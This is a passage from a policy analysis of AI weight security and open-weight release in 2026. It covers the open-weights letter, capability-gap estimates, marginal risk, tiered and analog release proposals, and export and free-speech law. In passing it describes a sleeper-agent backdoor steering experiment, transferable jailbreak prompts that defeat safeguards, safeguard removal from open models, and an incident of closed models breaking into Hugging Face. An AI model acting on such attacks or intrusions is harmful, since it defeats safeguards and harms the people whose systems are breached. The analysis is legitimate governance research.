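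Limits on outgoing data, like those in the draft standard for SL5, could also help to enforce a ban on large training runs. Data centres that train one model together have to exchange updates, which are about as large as the weights if they are not compressed. At one megabit per second, a single exchange for a model with one trillion 16-bit weights would take about 185 days, but the connection could still carry text answers. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code. Compressed updates would need less capacity, so the limit would have to be set well below what uncompressed updates require.

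States may also want to test each other's models. The visiting side needs to know that it is testing the real model, and the host doesn't want to reveal the weights. An enclave could in principle meet both needs, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. China would also have reason to distrust an enclave whose processor and GPU both came from American companies.

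Scher and Thiergart suggest data centres that both sides trust, where inspectors could rerun a sample of the work a country has declared. Each side would need to be sure that the building, chips and software could not leak its secrets or falsify the results. They call this "a tall order", and expect most of the methods they describe to need years of research.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to check material from nuclear weapons without revealing its design. A detector took detailed measurements, but a barrier around its electronics meant that inspectors saw only a red or green light. Neither side fully trusted the equipment, because the detector might record the owner's secrets and the owner might have rigged the light.

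As one remedy, arms-control researchers have proposed building several identical devices and letting the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take away and dismantle. States could do the same with AI servers, as long as the dismantled ones had never held weights. They could easily afford the spare machines, but a modern chip has billions of transistors, so inspectors might take one apart without finding a hidden change.

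## Staged and open release of weights

Auditors and courts need to examine a model for a limited time, while supporters of open-weight models want everyone to be able to keep a copy. Those supporters had to defend their position in Washington in the summer of 2026.

### The open letter and its signatories

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that news had emerged four days before the letter that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, and that none of the 25 companies sold access to a closed frontier model.

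*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, after their absence had drawn news coverage. The list eventually grew to more than 250 organisations. OpenAI's signature was surprising because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported two days before the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

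Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Masnick retorted in a headline that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that runs on its chips. Closed developers benefit from closer scrutiny of their open rivals. Each argument therefore needs checking, whoever makes it.

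### Independence and competition

The signatories argue that open weights protect customers from being locked into one supplier. A bank that has downloaded a model can keep running it through a bankruptcy, a price rise or an order like that of June 2026. The bank has this protection only because nobody can recall the weights, so a criminal who downloads the same file can also keep using it. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability.

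A customer's independence also depends on developers continuing to release weights. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but in the same speech asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Chinese releases stopped, a customer could keep the models it already had, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

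Open weights benefit competition mainly by lowering prices. Any company with servers can host an open model, so hosts compete and push the price towards the cost of computing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also signed the letter.

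Cheap open models could discourage companies from paying for expensive frontier research, especially if rivals train on their models' answers. The signatories accept that unlawful copying is a legitimate concern but want targeted rules against it. Amodei agrees with them on this and on customer control, and accepts that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Closed developers can still charge more for the hardest tasks, where being a few months ahead matters most.

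### Privacy and local use

A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines does not have to send patients' notes to anyone. It could get the same privacy from a closed model in an enclave, so privacy alone does not require the weights to be public. But an enclave needs expensive hardware and a developer willing to supply the model, while small open models need neither. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. In New Zealand, a broadcaster has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

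Running a model privately also hides misuse. Anthropic caught the hacking campaign it reported in November 2025 by comparing activity across accounts, which nobody can do when attackers run the model themselves. This matters mainly for the largest models, which few individuals can run at home but a criminal group could run on rented machines. Small models that run on a phone have few dangerous abilities.

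### Outside research and many examiners

Researchers with the weights can study a model's internal calculations, fine-tune it and repeat one another's experiments without asking the developer. Supervised access allows many of the same tests, but only for people the developer approves. However, Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source.

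The signatories also expect AI to become safer if many people examine it, as happened with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right. When a programmer finds and fixes a flaw in open-source software, others can read the fix and install it. Nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading a trillion weights, so examiners have to test the model, and fixing a flaw usually requires more training. People who want to misuse the model will keep the faulty version.

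Users will remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that this is often easy. He still wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, because otherwise the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that developers could make safeguards last longer by training a model to resist tampering, making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, or encrypting its parameters so that only someone with a key can modify it. All of these methods are at an early stage. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in a modular way.

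The argument for having many people examine a model is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws before an attack. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

The signatories answer that closed models also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about the July incident in which OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is good evidence that closed models are not necessarily safe, but it does not show that publishing those models would have been safer, since anyone could then have used them without OpenAI watching.

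### How far behind open models are

Much of the dispute depends on the gap between the best open and closed models. Analysts measure it by finding how much earlier a closed model first reached the best open model's score. If an open model scores 60 in December and the first closed model to do so came out in September, the gap is three months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used this kind of comparison and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in hacking ability. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that gap at four to seven months.

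| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Several kinds of task | 5 to 22 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | About 3 months |

Mozilla's estimate shows what a few months mean in practice. It uses the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. For closed models this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months corresponds to a ratio of

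2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74.

When a closed model can handle a 12-hour task, an open one can handle a task of about seven hours. A bank that needs a model for one-hour tasks would barely notice the difference.

The gap widens when a closed developer releases a new model and shrinks when an open one catches up, so a measurement from a single date can mislead. Raschka's figure excludes models that closed developers have not released, so the full gap to the frontier is larger.

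### When similar weights are already public

A common defence of open release is that it adds little risk when similar weights are already available. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this idea of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which considers how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a crime, and 20 succeed with the models and tools already available. If 23 would succeed with the new model, its release adds three successes.

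Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. It also reported that the model did not substantially advance on what other open models could do, though it might add slightly to their abilities in biology. This test is better evidence than a general benchmark because it measures the dangerous abilities directly and allows for someone removing the safeguards.

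A general score can hide a large difference in one field. Raschka's estimate implies that open models have already caught up overall with a closed model released four months ago. Epoch AI's estimate implies that they are still two or three months behind that model in hacking ability, so publishing its weights would help attackers. The two studies used different models and methods, but a developer that looked only at Raschka's would miss this risk.

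Small additions also accumulate. If each new open release makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, every developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little. After ten releases, the chance of success has grown by a factor of

1.1¹⁰ = 2.6.

A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, because it does not move when a competitor publishes something worse.

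Anthropic relied on marginal risk in June, when it said that other models could already do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5. The open letter made the same argument a month later, as The Next Web noted, but Anthropic was defending a hosted model. If its judgement had proved wrong, it could have switched Fable 5 off, as it did for other reasons on the evening of its June statement. A developer that misjudges the marginal risk of published weights cannot correct the mistake.

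A short gap can therefore be used to argue for or against release. Supporters can say that withholding a model with general abilities gains only about three months, during which honest users lose its benefits. Opponents can say that those months are valuable because defenders have a stronger model than attackers can download. Many security researchers give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, so a three-month lead covers roughly one such period, and Epoch AI's figure of six or seven months would cover two. Defenders get no lead if a developer publishes the frontier model itself.

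The best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, so an American developer could in principle publish a considerably stronger model without exceeding what anyone can already download. It would still have to check the model's hacking and biology capabilities separately.

### Arrangements between open and closed

Several proposals would release some models, or release them to some people, while holding others back.

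| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | If a recipient leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | The developer, using standards from AI safety institutes | Risk assessments and safety cases | The proposal sets no penalty |
| Vetted recipients | The developer or an access committee | The applicant's identity, purpose and security | The recipient may lose access and face a lawsuit, but the weights stay public |
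| Release after a delay or on retirement | The developer, or a schedule it has agreed to | The model's age, or a comparison with public models | A leak before the date brings the release forward |
| Analog models | Lawmakers set the rule and regulators enforce it | A size limit and the developer's security evaluation | The small model is public anyway, and the large one stays closed |

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes matching a model's openness to the evidence that it is safe. It describes four outcomes. Most models could remain open to everyone. Only verified researchers could download a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. Others could experiment with such a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. A model that no arrangement makes safe would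 stay closed.

A model's tier depends on the results of tests for specific threats, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods, with advice from specialists in biology, chemistry and national security. The developer would then present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the model is safe enough for a particular kind of release. Better safeguards or better ways of tracing copies could later move a model to a more open tier, but no one can move it back once the public has the weights.

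No government has adopted these tiers, so developers decide for themselves whether to follow them, and the tiers do little if the least careful developer can ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under extra protections because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those scores do not prove that R1 was as dangerous, but no common test existed to settle the question.

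**Vetted recipients.** For verified downloads, *Beyond the Binary* takes as its models two medical research collections, the American genetic database dbGaP and UK Biobank. Researchers apply, explain what they want to study and agree to security rules. Such checks keep out most people with bad intentions, but Meta's experience with LLaMA in 2023 shows how little it takes for a limited release to become a public one. If 100 research groups each had the 2% annual chance of a leak assumed earlier, the chance of at least one in a year would be

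1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87, or 87%.

A developer could put a different watermark in each copy to find out who leaked it, and then ban or sue them. That might make recipients more careful, but a university could hardly pay for the damage if the model were dangerous. UK Biobank has moved from sending out data to having researchers analyse it on a platform it controls. For models that would do serious harm if they leaked, a similar sandbox is a better choice than sending out copies.

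A staged release gives a developer time to watch for misuse before releasing a more capable model. In 2019, OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The method works best if the early stages reveal the danger. If a small model is harmless only because it is small, nine months without strong evidence of misuse are little reason to think the large one is safe.

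A developer can also wait until open models have caught up. The right delay depends on the field in which they catch up last:

| Delay after the closed release | General ability | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Open models have about caught up | The closed model is still 3 to 4 months ahead |
| 6 months | Open models are ahead | The closed model is up to a month ahead |
| 9 months | Open models are ahead | Open models are ahead |

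These figures hold only if the gaps of late 2026 persist, and they do not cover biology. Tying release to a condition is therefore safer than setting a date. The developer would publish the weights once public models surpass them on every tracked risk. Someone other than the developer should confirm this, since a company that wants good publicity might judge too leniently, and one that wants to protect its secrets might never find the condition met.

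Publishing a model's weights when its developer stops serving it would help customers who want a fixed version. It would also have pleased the users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. By its final withdrawal in February 2026, GPT-4o was 21 months old and open models had overtaken it on many tests, so its release would probably have added little to anyone's ability to do harm. Release would still carry another risk, because a developer cannot withdraw a faulty model from other people's machines. OpenAI could reverse its faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 because it ran the model itself.

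Retirement is also a commercial decision. A developer may drop an expensive model while it is still among the most capable, so the retirement date alone does not indicate whether the model is safe. Some developers publish old models. Elon Musk's xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a month after launching Grok 4. The leading laboratories generally do not publish theirs, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Their concern is plausible, since a published model gives imitators the full token probabilities that an API withholds.

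### Small public models distilled from closed ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring every laboratory that releases a frontier model to also publish a much smaller "analog" of it. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data and then distil the large model into it. Researchers could study the analog freely and pass on what they learn about the closed model's faults.

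The laboratory would publish the analog one to three months after deploying the large model. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many weights as the original, or 5 to 50 billion for a model with one trillion. The wide range helps to hide the size of the closed model. If a laboratory published an analog with 20 billion weights, outsiders could conclude only that the original had between 400 billion and 4 trillion.

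Laboratories would use a permissive licence and publish a description of the data and the training scripts. They would evaluate the analog's security themselves before release and report to regulators, and national AI institutes could audit the reports. A laboratory that did not comply could face a fine, a public notice or a temporary ban on new releases. Compliance would be voluntary for the first year.

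Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, put the cost of an analog with 8 billion weights at $92,759, mostly for computing. An analog of that size is too small for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so an analog near the upper size limit would have 140 billion. If the cost rises in proportion to size, that analog would cost about $1.6 million, a tiny part of a frontier developer's budget.

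It is harder to know whether findings about a small model apply to a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave when its input contained a trigger. The researchers found a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity, in a model with 0.5 billion weights. They converted the vector for use in models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and the share of triggers that worked fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. Another team moved vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

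The larger model in these tests was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, but under the proposal it would be 20 to 200 times the size. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only at full scale, and those are the ones that worry safety researchers most. For example, researchers can learn little about how to detect a complicated deception from a small model that cannot plan one.

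If repairs carry over from the analog to the closed model, attacks probably do too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to construct prompts that defeated safeguards, and many of the same prompts worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. An analog trained on the same data as the closed model would be even more useful for developing such attacks. The developer could use the analog to find them first, but would have only one to three months before everyone else could start.

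### The exemption from American review

The US government's review of new models before release does not cover open ones. In August, Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the voluntary tests cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials had told companies the tests would not cover Chinese open models either. The two accounts agree if the framework applies only to closed American models. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check this.

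The US government wants to encourage American open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that such models had an enormous role to play and that a formal system of regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. Open models were also less capable than closed ones at hacking, so a threshold set at the state of the art would not yet have covered them, even without an exemption.

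Still, the exemption removes a check where mistakes are hardest to correct. It might also tempt a company to release a very capable model openly to avoid review. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities increase sharply. But once people have downloaded the weights, a later review could only warn the public and guide the next release.

Amodei instead proposes testing the most capable open and closed models and exempting weaker ones. He thinks tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI. Testers would face a difficult choice with open models. If they count what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards, a sufficiently capable open model may fail however carefully its developer trained it. If they test only the original version, they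 ignore what people will do with it.

### An antitrust safe harbour in return for releases

In October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed attaching a condition to the antitrust safe harbour that American AI laboratories want from Congress. The safe harbour would legally protect rivals that work together on security threats such as theft and distillation. Laboratories that used it would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

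The Manhattan Institute argues that developers build on Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so they cannot plan around the next one. It also cites US government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. Regular American releases would give companies an alternative to Chinese models and let them plan for the next version.

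Upadhyay and colleagues' analog proposal keeps its small models too weak to compete with the originals, whereas the Manhattan Institute wants models good enough to win customers from Qwen and DeepSeek. Such models would be more useful to banks and also to criminals, so the evaluation matters far more. The laboratories would also need a reason to pass it, because a company that could keep the safe harbour while its models failed every time would have little incentive to make a version that was safe to publish.

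The antitrust exemption, the other half of the trade, is also controversial. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for one "a ruse" two weeks before the proposal appeared. If Congress refuses the exemption, this plan gives the laboratories no reason to open their models.

### Export controls and free speech

Export controls have little effect on weights that are already public. American export law generally does not cover published information, and a rule against sending a file abroad is pointless when people abroad can download it. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw those controls.

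*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right points. One is before publication, when an order like the one Anthropic received in June would presumably stop an American developer from posting the same model's weights online, since foreigners could then download them. Another is the supply of chips. Amodei favours strict limits on chip sales to China because they would slow the training of powerful models, whether or not the developer meant to publish them.

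A ban on using Chinese open models would be harder to justify on safety grounds. It would bind law-abiding American companies, and Amodei doubts that many dangerous users are among them. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether the government could carry out a ban on open-weight models. The government could order American cloud companies and platforms to remove the files, but copies would remain on private machines and foreign sites. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had considered a ban and decided against it.

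Stopping an American developer from publishing weights also raises a constitutional question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection because researchers publish and study them. The government could reply that people read source code but only run weights, so a restriction would target the file's function rather than its expression.

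Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Courts have long required such protections when officials must approve something before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a court, and a burden of proof that fell on the censor. A licensing system for weights that met these requirements would be very different from the June order, which took effect at once and gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern.

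Those protections would not change the fact that a release of weights cannot be undone. If a court wrongly allows publication, a higher court can reverse the judgment but cannot bring back the weights, whereas a wrongly upheld restriction delays the developer until a higher court lifts it. A judge could keep the restriction in place until the appeal is over, but with open models only about three months behind, even a fast appeal might outlast the model's lead.
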